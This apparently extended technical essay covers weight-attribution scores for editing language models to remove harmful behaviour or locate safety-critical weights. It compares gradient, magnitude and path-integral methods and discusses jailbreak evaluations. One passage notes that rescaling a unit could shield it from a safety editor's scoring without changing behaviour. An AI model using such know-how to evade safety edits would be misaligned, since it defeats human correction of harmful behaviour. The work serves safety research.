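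Some attribution methods already use a checkpoint as the baseline. *LCA* (2019) splits the change in loss during training among the parameters by multiplying each parameter's gradient by its movement at each step. These signed amounts add up to the total change in loss, apart from approximation error, so the method satisfies completeness along the actual training path. It has to follow that path, so an editor who receives only the finished model can't use it. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) requires only the two endpoints. It sets each group of weights somewhere between its values in the two checkpoints and learns which groups account for a difference in behaviour.

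Integrated gradients also give a score of zero to anything that already equals its baseline value. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even when the picture shows a blackbird. When the baseline for weights is zero, this is harmless, because zeroing a weight that is already zero changes nothing. When the baseline is the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, every weight that fine-tuning left unchanged scores zero, including weights that the harmful behaviour depends on. Those scores are right for an editor who can only undo the fine-tuning, but badly misleading for one who plans to delete weights.

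The sensitivity axiom also needs adjusting. It applies only when the model and the baseline differ in a single weight, which almost never happens because a trained model differs from the all-zero baseline in practically every weight. The useful version for an editor compares the model with a copy in which only one weight is set to zero. If this ablation has a nonzero effect, the weight's score should also be nonzero.

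### Null weights

For the layer with three outputs, the signed score W·∂H/∂W is positive for a weight that promotes harm and negative for one that suppresses it. Zeroing a weight changes H by the negative of its score.

| Weight | Magnitude times activation | Weight times gradient, unsigned | Weight times gradient, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to h1 | 4 | 4 | +4 |
| Input 2 to h1 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
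| Input 1 to h2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 to h2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 to h3 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Input 2 to h3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 18.5 | 12 | 0 |

H doesn't depend on h2, so the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for both weights into h2. Magnitude times activation fails this test because its formula doesn't include H. Weight times gradient and integrated gradients both pass because a weight that never affects H has a gradient of zero.

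An editor needs null weights to score zero. Zeroing a null weight doesn't change the model's harmfulness, but an editor usually zeroes a fixed share of the weights, so each null weight it selects takes the place of one that matters. A weight that is null for harm may also be important for utility. If the model relies on h2 for grammar, the edit damages its grammar without making it less harmful.

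The axiom covers very few weights in a real language model, because nearly every weight slightly affects some output. An editor would like a stronger rule, that a weight scores zero whenever ablating it has no effect in this particular model. That rule conflicts with completeness. Suppose H is the maximum of two weights that both equal 1. Zeroing either one leaves H at 1, so the rule would give both a score of zero, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, report similar contradictions when they try to make the axiom local.

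Magnitude times activation also violates symmetry. Suppose one weight of 1 connects an input of 4 to an output that counts once in H, and another weight of 1 connects an input of 1 to an output that counts four times. The two weights are interchangeable, since each adds 4 to H, but their scores are 4 and 1. Weight times gradient gives both a score of 4. An editor can do without symmetry more easily than any other axiom, because if two weights are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which one the edit changes first.

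### When the gradient vanishes

Magnitude times activation, when computed over every token, never gives a score of zero to a weight that matters. The score is zero only if the weight is zero or its input is zero on every token, and in both cases removing the weight changes nothing. Weight times gradient, however, can give a score of zero to a weight that matters.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. If x is a weight with a value of 2, zeroing it lowers f from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so weight times gradient is zero too. Integrated gradients instead multiply the weight by the average gradient between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 for the first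 half of that range and 0 for the second, so the score is 2·½ = 1, which equals the ablation effect.

A refusal loss has a flat region of this kind wherever the model is confident. Consider a choice between refusing and complying, with a logit gap z in favour of refusing. The probability of refusal is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss is L = −log p, and its gradient is

∂L/∂z = −(1 − p)

As p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero. Suppose z = 10, so that the model refuses with a probability of 99.995%, and one weight contributes 12 to the gap. Weight times gradient predicts that zeroing this weight will raise the loss by 12 · 0.000045, or about 0.0005. In fact, z falls to −2, the probability of refusal drops to 12%, and the loss rises by about 2.13, almost 4,000 times the predicted amount.

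In this two-way choice, the factor 1 − p shrinks every weight's score on the prompt equally, so it doesn't change the ranking for that prompt, but it distorts the ranking when an editor pools prompts. For example, refusal and compliance might be equally likely on a second prompt (z = 0), and a second weight might contribute 1 to the gap there and nothing on the first prompt. Its score is then 1 · 0.5 = 0.5. If the first weight has no effect on the second prompt, the second weight scores over 900 times as high as the first. Yet zeroing the second weight only lowers the probability of refusal on one prompt from 50% to 27%, while zeroing the first turns a near-certain refusal into probable compliance. The same distortion occurs within one response, because a loss sums over many tokens and those the model predicts with near certainty contribute almost nothing.

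Wei and colleagues used calibration data containing refusals that the model wrote itself. A model usually gives such refusals a high probability, so the importance scores may depend mainly on the few tokens that were less probable. They also built a version of the data with only the opening judgement of each response, such as an apology. This removes the routine text that follows, but it doesn't help if the model already gives the apology a very high probability.

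Using the logit gap z as the harm measure avoids the problem at the model's output. The gradient of z with respect to itself is always 1, so in the example the first weight scores 12 and the second scores 1. Arora and colleagues use a difference between logits as the target for the gradient methods they compare. They note that it captures partial effects too small to change the model's answer, but that it has no upper limit, so a few large values can dominate an average. Using the logit gap doesn't help with flat regions inside the network, such as a unit that one large input has already switched off. An editor needs a path integral or an actual deletion to detect those.

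### Signs and averages

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that completeness gives a score's sign its meaning. If the scores add up to the whole change from H(W′) to H(W), a positive score is a weight's contribution to increasing H, and a negative score is its contribution to decreasing H. Taking the absolute value removes this distinction, which is why the unsigned gradient score in the table ranks a suppressing weight first.

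For an editor who zeroes, shrinks or amplifies weights without retraining them, a weight's sign matters more than its exact rank. This is because choosing the wrong weight among those that promote harm makes the edit less effective, while choosing one that suppresses harm makes the model more harmful.

An importance score is linear if its value for a weighted sum of measures is the same weighted sum of its values for each measure. The harm measure over a calibration set is an average over prompts, so a linear score for the whole set is the average of the scores for single prompts. If H is the logit for complying minus the logit for refusing, a linear score for H is the score for the first logit minus the score for the second. Signed weight times gradient is linear because differentiation is linear. Magnitude times activation is not, because it gives H and −H the same scores, while a linear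 method would give them scores with opposite signs.

Wei and colleagues average absolute values over the examples, which breaks linearity. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the harm measure on one prompt and subtracts 3 on another, while a second weight adds 1 on both. The average of the absolute values is 3 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so the first ranks higher, even though zeroing it leaves the average harm measure unchanged and zeroing the second lowers it by 1.

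Averaging absolute values is still useful because a weight's opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out in a signed average. Wei and colleagues wanted a low score to mean that removing the weight has little effect on any calibration example, and the absolute value is right for that purpose. An editor choosing which weights to delete also needs the signed average. Keeping the signed score for each prompt lets the editor compute both averages and subtract a utility score from a harm score, which would be meaningless with unsigned scores.

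### Do the scores need to add up?

In the table, the signed scores sum to zero, which equals H(W) − H(0) because H is linear in the weights. The unsigned scores sum to 12 and the magnitude-times-activation scores sum to 18.5, but neither total corresponds to anything the model does.

In a deeper network, even the signed scores add up to the wrong total, though the error is harmless in one class of networks. Take a network of L layers with ReLU units and no constants b, and let H be a logit or a logit gap. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number c multiplies H by c. For any function that scales this way, the signed scores in that layer, each a weight times its gradient, sum to H. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves that this total is the same for every layer, and that the scores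 of the weights into each hidden unit have the same sum as the scores of the weights out of it. The signed scores therefore sum to L·H over the whole network instead of H.

Integrated gradients correct this. On the straight path from zero, the weights are αW, with α going from 0 to 1. All L layers shrink by the factor α, so H shrinks by α^L and each gradient by α^(L−1). This gives

IG_i = W_i · ∂H/∂W_i · ∫₀¹ α^(L−1) dα = (W_i · ∂H/∂W_i) / L

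Every score is divided by the same number, so the total is now H and the ranking hasn't changed. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves the corresponding result for input features, which makes it unnecessary to compute the integral. For an editor of such a network, the only benefit of a path integral would be the correct total.

The equal totals skew comparisons between layers, which matters more to an editor than completeness does. If every layer's scores sum to the same amount, a layer with more weights has a lower average score. Tanaka and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scoring weights across a whole network emptied its largest layers first. For the same reason, an editor who picks the highest-scoring weights across the whole network would tend to pick from its smallest layers, whether or not those layers have more to do with harm.

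This result doesn't carry over exactly to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Many have constants in their layers, and Tanaka and colleagues show that a layer's total then falls short of the output by the scores of all the constants in that layer and later ones. The smooth activation functions in most language models also don't scale the way ReLU does, and scaling up the weights that decide where attention goes makes attention sharper instead of making the output larger.

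Normalisation changes what the scores add up to. Tanaka and colleagues consider batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard size. Scaling the weights that enter such a unit therefore has no effect, so their signed scores sum to zero. Language models typically normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. If we double all the weights that write to the stream, which are the token embeddings and the output matrices of every block, normalisation cancels the change. Their signed scores therefore sum to approximately zero, however large H is.

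Residual connections can change the ranking itself. They let a signal skip blocks, so H contains terms that pass through different numbers of matrices. A minimal case is

H = a + b·c, with a = 4, b = 2 and c = 3

Here a is a weight on a short route, and b and c are two weights on a longer one. Weight times gradient scores a at 4 and b and c at 6 each, for a total of 16. Integrated gradients leave a at 4 but halve b and c to 3 each. The total is then 10, which equals H, so they satisfy completeness. But they rank a as the first weight to delete, even though zeroing a lowers H by only 4 and zeroing b lowers it by 6.

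Completeness requires scores to add up to the total effect, so weights that act together must share the credit. The weights b and c together produce 6 units of harm, and deleting either one removes all 6, but scores that add up can't give 6 to both. A score of 6 for each correctly predicts the effect of deleting one weight, but it doubles the real effect when an editor deletes both. Scores of 3 and 3 give the right total for that edit. An editor needs the scores of the edited weights to predict the effect of the edit, and completeness relative to zero guarantees this only when the edit zeroes the entire model.

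Completeness becomes useful again when the baseline is the edited model. The scores of the edited weights then sum exactly to the measured effect of the edit, and the other weights score zero because they don't change. These scores can't help choose which weights to edit, but they can show afterwards which parts of the edit contributed to the intended effect and which counteracted it.

### Does pruning the lowest scores reveal harmful weights?

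A published result shows that omitting the sign from a score can matter a lot. Besides deleting high-scoring weights, Wei and colleagues tried deleting those with the lowest safety scores, hypothesizing that these might harm safety. They scored weights on the short refusals, using either magnitude times activation or unsigned weight times gradient, and deleted increasing shares of the lowest-scoring weights. As a control, they deleted the same shares at random.

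Deleting weights at random lowered average accuracy below 50% once 10% of them were gone, and made the model noticeably less safe. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights left accuracy mostly stable and made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate how it samples words and to attacks that append an optimised string to the prompt. Wei and colleagues conclude that the weights their scores rate least important for safety may undermine it, and that this supports their way of measuring importance.

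The conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. A weight that strongly undermines refusal has a large effect on the refusal loss, so an unsigned score ranks it near the top, alongside weights that strongly support refusal. The weights ranked lowest by weight times gradient have little estimated effect in either direction. Those ranked lowest by magnitude times activation carry little signal, which doesn't show whether they support or undermine refusal. In the layer with three outputs, the lowest-scoring weight by magnitude times activation is the null weight from input 2 to h2.

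Random deletion also removes weights that the model needs, so the control shows only that low-scoring weights matter less than average ones. That makes the scores good for pruning, but it doesn't show that low-scoring weights work against safety.

The improvement may still be real. The edit removes hundreds of millions of weights, and individually negligible effects could add up if most of them have the same sign. The model was probably close to certain about its refusals on the calibration prompts, so some weights with vanishing gradients there might matter a lot under attack. A weight whose input is active mainly during attacks would also score low on plain requests. In the last two cases, some low-scoring weights would undermine safety, but their low scores wouldn't be evidence of it. The results for the optimised strings have a simpler possible explanation, which Wei and colleagues raise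 when discussing how much those results vary. They computed the strings on the original model, and the strings may not transfer to a modified one.

A signed score would let an editor test the hypothesis properly. The editor could compute the logit gap on prompts that include the attacks, divide the lowest-scoring weights into those that promote compliance and those that promote refusal, and delete each group separately. If the hypothesis is right, deleting the weights that promote compliance should make the model safer, and deleting those that promote refusal should make it less safe. If both deletions help equally, the improvement comes from pruning in general.

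### Doubts about the axioms

The most serious criticism of the axioms is that an attribution can satisfy them and still fail at what people use attributions for. One such use is predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in one feature near its current value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no test based only on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do this better than random guessing.

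The proof relies on completeness making the scores depend on the function's value at the baseline, far from the input. One can therefore leave the function unchanged near the input, change it elsewhere, and produce any attribution one likes. A feature with a score of zero may matter a great deal, and increasing a feature with a positive score may lower the output. Even for a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under the paper's conditions. Plain gradients always give the right answer for small enough changes. In experiments on eight datasets, integrated gradients and a popular Shapley method performed close to chance. Simpler local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat random guessing.

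The result carries over to weights. Let H = w₁·(2w₂ − 1), with both weights equal to 1, so that H = 1. On the straight path from zero, where both weights equal α, the gradient for w₁ is 2α − 1, which averages to zero. Integrated gradients therefore give w₁ a score of 0 and w₂ a score of 1, which correctly add up to 1. But zeroing w₁ alone lowers H from 1 to 0. The score for w₁ is wrong because the path also shrinks w₂, which the editor did not intend to change. Weight times gradient gives w₁ the correct score of 1.

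Path integrals work in flat regions, where plain gradients fail, but they introduce errors from parts of weight space that the edit never reaches. Integrating along a path that changes only one weight, from zero to its trained value, would avoid both problems. That integral equals the ablation effect, and it requires a separate computation for every weight.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. This suits safety editing, where the task is already precise: the editor changes specific weights in a specific way and checks whether harmful output falls. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attributions measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and count as causal effects only under rarely stated assumptions. Zeroing a weight and running the model is an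 intervention, so it measures the causal effect without those assumptions, at least for the prompts the editor tries.

Arora and colleagues follow the recommendation differently, by training an ordering of components on the task itself. Each training step leaves a randomly chosen number of components unchanged, so the ordering has to work at every cutoff. After one step, the expected result is a version of integrated gradients, and further training moves the ordering away from it. They argue that the impossibility result doesn't apply, because their method learns an ordering instead of amounts that must add up, and because it optimises the task directly. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a model's behaviour, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The quality of the ordering is still limited by the quality of the loss that defines the task.

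*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, as the paper defines those terms. The proof starts from the existence of equally good models that rely on different features. This is a problem for anyone who wants a ranking to hold across retrained models, but less of a problem for an editor repairing a single model.

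Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the axioms are too restrictive. They show that, for a smooth function, any method satisfying completeness, dummy (which they call sensitivity) and linearity must equal gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the function, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of features times the function's greatest curvature. Methods that satisfy the axioms would then be close to gradient times input and share its known faults. They therefore drop completeness and dummy, keep linearity, and build attributions from very simple functions.

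The bound is weak for weights, because it grows with the number of variables and a language model has billions of weights. Two signed scores already give different rankings in the a + b·c example. The objection to completeness matches what an editor finds in practice, but the case for dropping the dummy axiom is weaker. A pixel that the model ignores does no harm in a heat map, but an editor will delete a null weight that has a high score.

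## Should two networks that compute the same function get the same scores?

Implementation invariance, the remaining axiom, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, so the network's internal construction shouldn't matter. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two different sets of weights can produce the same function. Training may end at either one, and the credit a pixel gets shouldn't depend on which.

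Gradients give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, because the derivative of the output with respect to an input does not depend on how the network computes that function. Methods that remove inputs and observe the output also meet this requirement because they use only the function, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards layer by layer, do not meet it because they replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn warn that scores from such methods may carry information about the network's architecture.

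### A weaker rule for weights

The axiom can't apply literally to weights, because the weights are the implementation. A network that multiplies its input by 6 computes the same function as one that multiplies it by 2 and then by 3. The first has one weight and the second has two, so their scores can't be matched one to one.

The problem remains even when the two networks have the same shape. In an attention head, the value projection turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output projection writes a mixture of these to the residual stream. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that any invertible change of basis between the two projections leaves the head's output unchanged, so the output determines only the product of their matrices.

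For example, suppose a head computes two values, 3 and 1, and the harm measure H is their sum. We can rewrite the head so that it computes their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and the output projection reads only the sum. H is 4 in both versions. In the original, zeroing the weights that produce the first value lowers H by 3, and zeroing those that produce the second lowers it by 1. In the rewritten version, the effects are 4 and 0. Even exact ablation effects have changed, because the weights now compute different values.

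In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves an extreme version of this for low-rank adapters. These are small additions that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, each stored as a product of two thin matrices. Deleting one numbered component can change that product by any amount above a fixed minimum, depending on the basis.

Under the weaker rule, scores should stay the same whenever a rewriting preserves the network's function and each weight's role. A weight keeps its role if zeroing it before the rewriting changes the function in the same way as zeroing its counterpart afterwards. Exact ablation effects satisfy this rule by definition. Renumbering the hidden units preserves roles, but mixing them generally does not. Rescaling is the most important role-preserving rewriting for importance scores.

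### Rescaling a hidden unit

Suppose a hidden unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by c makes its activation c times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels this exactly, so the network still computes the same function.

| Quantity | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight |
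|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | multiplied by c | divided by c |
| Activation entering the weight | unchanged | multiplied by c |
| Magnitude times activation | multiplied by c | unchanged |
| Gradient of H | divided by c | multiplied by c |
| Weight times gradient | unchanged | unchanged |
| Ablation effect | unchanged | unchanged |

In the layer with three outputs, we can multiply the weights into h1 by 3 and have the later layers divide h1 by 3:

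H = h1/3 + 0·h2 − h3 = 18/3 − 6 = 0

H is unchanged, but the magnitude-times-activation score of the weight from input 1 to h1 rises from 4 to 12, moving it from third place to first. The outgoing weight from h1 keeps its score, since 1·6 = (1/3)·18. For the weight from input 1 to h1, weight times gradient is still 3·(4/3) = 4, and zeroing the weight still lowers H by 4.

With a factor of 4 instead of 3, the two weights into h1 score 16 and 8, and the null weight with a score of 6 drops to third. Zeroing the two top-scoring weights now lowers H to −6, whereas it raised H to 5 in the original version. The same editing rule therefore repairs one model and damages another that computes the same function.

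The score changes under rescaling because it omits δ, the sensitivity of H to the output that the weight feeds. Rescaling multiplies the output by c and divides δ by c, so a score that included both would stay the same. Someone who wanted to protect a unit from an editor could use rescaling to shrink its incoming weights until their scores fell below the cutoff, without changing the model's behavior.

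Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, measured how much rescaling can harm magnitude pruning. They trained an image classifier, multiplied randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096, and divided the matching weights in the next layer by the same factors. They then pruned the network, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and retrained it. With 80% of the weights removed, accuracy was 66.5% without rescaling and 15.8% with it. With 20% removed, rescaling made almost no difference.

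They also tested a score that multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then adds up the products for all paths through a given weight. Any path that enters a hidden unit also leaves it, so the factor c cancels. This score gave 66.0% with or without rescaling. But it uses no data, so it can't distinguish harmful behaviour from any other kind.

### Where a transformer allows rescaling

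The MLP in many language models is gated. It has three matrices, and unit k computes

a_k = SiLU(g_k) · u_k

where g_k comes from the gate projection, u_k from the up projection, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The down projection then writes a_k to the residual stream. Since u_k enters only by multiplication, we can scale row k of the up projection by c and divide column k of the down projection by c. The gate allows no such change, because SiLU isn't proportional: SiLU(3) is about 2.86, while 3·SiLU(1) is about 2.19. An MLP without a gate that uses a smooth activation function has no exact rescaling of this kind.

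Attention allows two rescalings, one between the value and output projections and one between the query and key projections. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and only their product matters.

| Pair of matrices | First matrix's magnitude-times-activation scores | Second matrix's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Up and down projections | multiplied by c | unchanged |
| Value and output projections | multiplied by c | unchanged |
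| Query and key projections | multiplied by c | divided by c |

Each MLP unit can have its own factor. Kim notes that each attention head can too, except that query heads sharing one key head and one value head must all use the same factor. The rotations that many models use to encode word order don't interfere with this scaling.

The outputs of the down and output projections do not have this freedom. The block adds them to the residual stream, so rescaling one output would change its weight relative to the rest of the stream. Normalisation restricts rewritings further. Kim excludes rewritings that involve normalisation or residual additions because they hold only approximately or depend on the implementation. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) likewise treats such details as reducing the symmetry of an idealised transformer.

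Rescaling happens in practice. Kim points out that some quantization tools equalise the ranges of weights in adjacent layers, while others move scale from the activations into the weights that multiply them. An editor who receives a model processed this way can't assume that it still has the scales training produced.

This matters especially for edits that copy weights from another model. In the earlier fine-tuning example, the weight from input 1 to h3 fell from 2 to 1.25, and restoring the old value lowered H from 0 to −3. Suppose a tool had rescaled the fine-tuned model before this repair, multiplying the weights into h3 by 4, which made them 5 and 4, and dividing the outgoing weight by 4. Copying the old value of 2 into this version gives h3 = 2·4 + 4·1 = 12, which has the same effect on later layers as 3 did before rescaling, so the repair raises H to 3 and makes the model more harmful.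 Any score that compares a weight with its value in a checkpoint has the same problem, so the editor must first put both models on the same scale.

### Comparing rows, matrices and layers

Rescaling multiplies all the scores in a row by the same factor, which preserves their order. In the next matrix, the changes in magnitude and activation cancel. Ranking weights within each row by magnitude times activation therefore gives the same order however the model is scaled. Ranking by magnitude alone can change the order, because a row of the next matrix contains weights from many units, each of which may have a different factor. This supports the row-by-row rule of Sun and colleagues independently of their pruning results.

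The rule still assumes that every output needs the same share of the edits, so it can be consistently wrong. In the layer with three outputs, it raises H by 1 no matter how the rows are scaled.

Pooling the rows of a matrix into one ranking lets the editor concentrate on a few outputs, but it assumes that a change of a given size matters equally in every output. In the up, value, query and key projections, the size of an output is partly arbitrary. For example, the method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ranks weights across a whole matrix, so rescaling the rows of an up projection could change which 4% of its weights the method edits. In the down and output projections, the residual stream fixes the scale, so this objection doesn't apply, though the sensitivity of H may still differ greatly from row to row.

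A single ranking for the whole model requires a stronger assumption, because it compares a change in a query with a change in an MLP unit or in the residual stream. Comparing scores across depths is also a problem, because each block reads a normalised residual stream, so the same change has less effect where the stream is larger.

Weight times gradient doesn't require these assumptions, because every score estimates the change in H from zeroing that weight. Scores from different rows and layers are therefore comparable to the extent that the first-order estimate is accurate.

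Gradients alone can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Kim proves that if each component can be rescaled independently and has non-zero gradients on both sides, the scaling factors can be chosen to produce any ranking by gradient size. In one test, Kim rescaled the queries and keys of ELECTRA, a language model trained to classify film reviews, and confirmed that its predictions stayed the same. Kim then removed the 15% of attention heads with the smallest gradients from both the original and the rescaled model. The two lists of 22 removed heads differed in only four places, but the pruned original classified 50.92% of the reviews correctly, about as well as chance, while the pruned rescaled model classified 94.84% correctly.

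### Why every layer has the same total

Weight-times-gradient scores have a different complication when an editor compares layers. As the last section noted, Tanaka and colleagues proved that the signed scores in a ReLU network without constants have the same total in every layer. This conservation law follows from rescaling. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, H doesn't change, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

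Σ_in W · ∂H/∂W − Σ_out W · ∂H/∂W = 0

The scores entering a unit therefore have the same sum as the scores leaving it.

Tanaka and colleagues prove this directly. Let z be the unit's weighted input and a = ReLU(z) its activation. The incoming scores sum to z·∂H/∂z, because z is the sum of the weights times their inputs. The outgoing scores sum to a·∂H/∂a. These sums are equal because ReLU(z) = z·ReLU′(z). Each weight between two hidden layers leaves one unit and enters another, so summing over the units in each layer shows that every layer's weights have the same total score, through to the output.

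The argument from rescaling also works inside a transformer wherever the rescaling is exact. For each unit of a gated MLP, the signed scores in its row of the up projection have the same sum as those in its column of the down projection. The same is true of the value and output projections for each head or group of heads. The argument doesn't imply that different blocks have equal totals.

Equal totals explain how a pruner can empty a whole layer. If two layers each have a total score of 10, the average score is 0.01 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.1 in a layer of 100. If the scores lie close to these averages, deleting every weight that scores below 0.05 removes the entire larger layer and none of the smaller one. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse. No signal can pass through an empty layer, so the network can no longer be trained, even though weights remain elsewhere. When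 this happened to image classifiers that they had pruned before training, accuracy dropped suddenly. Some scores emptied the largest layer first, but magnitude emptied the widest layers first and random deletion emptied the smallest.

The law holds exactly only for signed scores. SNIP uses their absolute values, which can add up to far more than the signed scores do. Tanaka and colleagues still found that average SNIP scores were roughly inversely proportional to layer size, even in networks with batch normalisation, where the law does not hold.

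Their remedy is to delete weights in many small rounds and recompute the scores each time. As a layer shrinks, its fixed total score is spread over fewer weights, so the remaining weights score higher and are less likely to be deleted next. They prove that this prevents layer collapse whenever it is avoidable, if all scores are positive, every layer has the same total score, and each round removes less than one layer's total whenever possible. Their own method uses 100 rounds.

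A safety editor's deletions tend to concentrate in small matrices. If four query heads share one value head, the value projection has a quarter as many weights as the matching part of the output projection, so its average signed score is four times as high. This higher average is appropriate because each value weight feeds four heads, so zeroing one should have a larger effect on average. But the score estimates the effect of deleting one weight at a time, and the estimates become unreliable once many deletions fall in the same small matrix. Recomputing the scores between small batches of deletions, or limiting the share deleted from any one matrix, reduces this risk.

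### Does the scale of a trained model carry information?

A defender of magnitude could reply that these rescaled models are artificial, and that the scale a model learns in training isn't arbitrary. There is good support for this. When gradient descent takes very small steps, half the square of a weight changes at the rate

d/dt (½W²) = −W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the training loss. The right-hand side is a signed weight-times-gradient score for the loss, apart from its sign, so the conservation law applies to it. The squared lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights therefore grow by equal amounts. If both start small and grow much larger, they end up nearly equal.

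Tanaka and colleagues found a similar pattern between the layers of an image classifier, where the average squared weight in each layer moved during training towards being inversely proportional to the layer's size. Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would balance the paired projections in eight public models. Applying those factors would change the affected magnitude-times-activation scores by at most about 20%. But these measurements cover whole projections, so individual heads or MLP units may be further out of balance.

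In a balanced unit, the length of the incoming weights gives some information about the function. Rescaling a unit changes the length of its incoming weights, p, and of its outgoing weights, q, but not their product, which limits how strongly the unit can pass a signal from its inputs to its outputs. In a balanced unit p = q, so the product is p², and a unit with larger incoming weights can pass a stronger signal. This may help explain why pruning by magnitude worked as well as pruning by path score when Gonon and colleagues left their network as trained.

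The equation assumes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, but language models are usually trained with optimisers that adjust the step for each weight and don't obey the law exactly. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, does push towards balance, because that sum is smallest for a given product when p = q. More importantly, the strength of a route is still a form of reachability, so a balanced unit may carry a strong signal that suppresses harm or has nothing to do with it.

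If the learned scale is meaningful because the weights are balanced, the editor can restore that balance before scoring. If the incoming weights have length p and the outgoing weights have length q, multiplying the incoming weights by √(q/p) and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number makes both lengths √(pq). When Kim did this before ranking heads by gradient size across whole models, the original and rescaled versions selected the same heads in all 14 tests. Kim adds that a selection can still harm accuracy even when both versions agree on it.

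Another option is to build the output weights into the score, as Shi and colleagues do. In a gated MLP, rescaling multiplies a unit's average activation by c and divides the length of its output weights by c, so their score stays the same without any balancing.

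## How can a score be made specific to harmful behaviour?

A score can carry a sign, give null weights zero and stay the same under rescaling, yet still lead an editor to the wrong weights. Suppose H is the log-probability of a harmful reply, and one weight helps the model form grammatical sentences. Zeroing that weight makes the harmful reply less likely, so an accurate score for H must rank the weight highly, even though zeroing it also makes every other coherent reply less likely.

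### Weights that serve every kind of text

According to Wei and colleagues, a model refusing a request for five steps to commit fraud has to understand that the user wants a series of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and compose a reply that declines. Only recognising the illegality is specific to safety. The rest is instruction following and writing, and the weights behind those abilities can also score highly on harmful prompts.

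Their 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat show the effect of ignoring this. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores also cut mean accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, whether the scores came from magnitude times activation or weight times gradient. Wei and colleagues suggest that the edit damaged the model's ability to write grammatical text, which undermined its refusals. Such damage would have lowered the model's measured safety, because the safety test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

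Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, measured the overlap in three models and seven languages. They switched off single rows or columns of the attention matrices and scored each by how far the model's output embedding moved. They then listed the same share of top scorers for jailbreak prompts and for harmless ones. Between 90.8% and 95.1% of the units on the harmless list were also on the jailbreak list. Since the lists are equally long, fewer than one in ten of the top units for jailbreak prompts were specific to them. A better estimate of causal effects wouldn't solve the problem, because these scores come from actual interventions and the units do affect replies to jailbreaks, along with most other replies.

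An editor therefore also needs a score to be specific to harmful behaviour, meaning that it is high only for weights whose removal would lower H and leave a utility measure U roughly unchanged. This property involves two functions, whereas the axioms of feature attribution deal with one at a time. A feature attribution explains a single prediction, so if a pixel helps a network recognise a fireboat, it doesn't matter that the same pixel would help it recognise a dock. An editor changes the model for every prompt, so a weight's other uses count against deleting it. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent a grammar weight from scoring high, because the weight isn't null for H.

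Some papers also use "specific" in narrower senses. Shi and colleagues attribute "functional specificity" to their safety units because masking them badly damaged safety but affected general abilities about as little as masking random units in the same layers. Eswar and colleagues call a selection of rows specific if zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer doesn't reproduce the effect of zeroing the selected ones. Because this test shows only that the choice of rows matters, and the chosen rows could still be useful for other tasks, Eswar and colleagues measure utility separately.

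### Removing shared weights from the list

The usual remedy is a set difference. Wei and colleagues compute weight-times-gradient scores on refusals of harmful requests, and again on ordinary instructions with safety-related ones filtered out. They take the top weights for the refusals and remove any that are also among the top weights for the ordinary instructions. Zhang and colleagues do the same with their attention units. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, apply the set difference to MLP units, using a score that combines gradients and activations over the response tokens. They use 802 jailbreak prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers.

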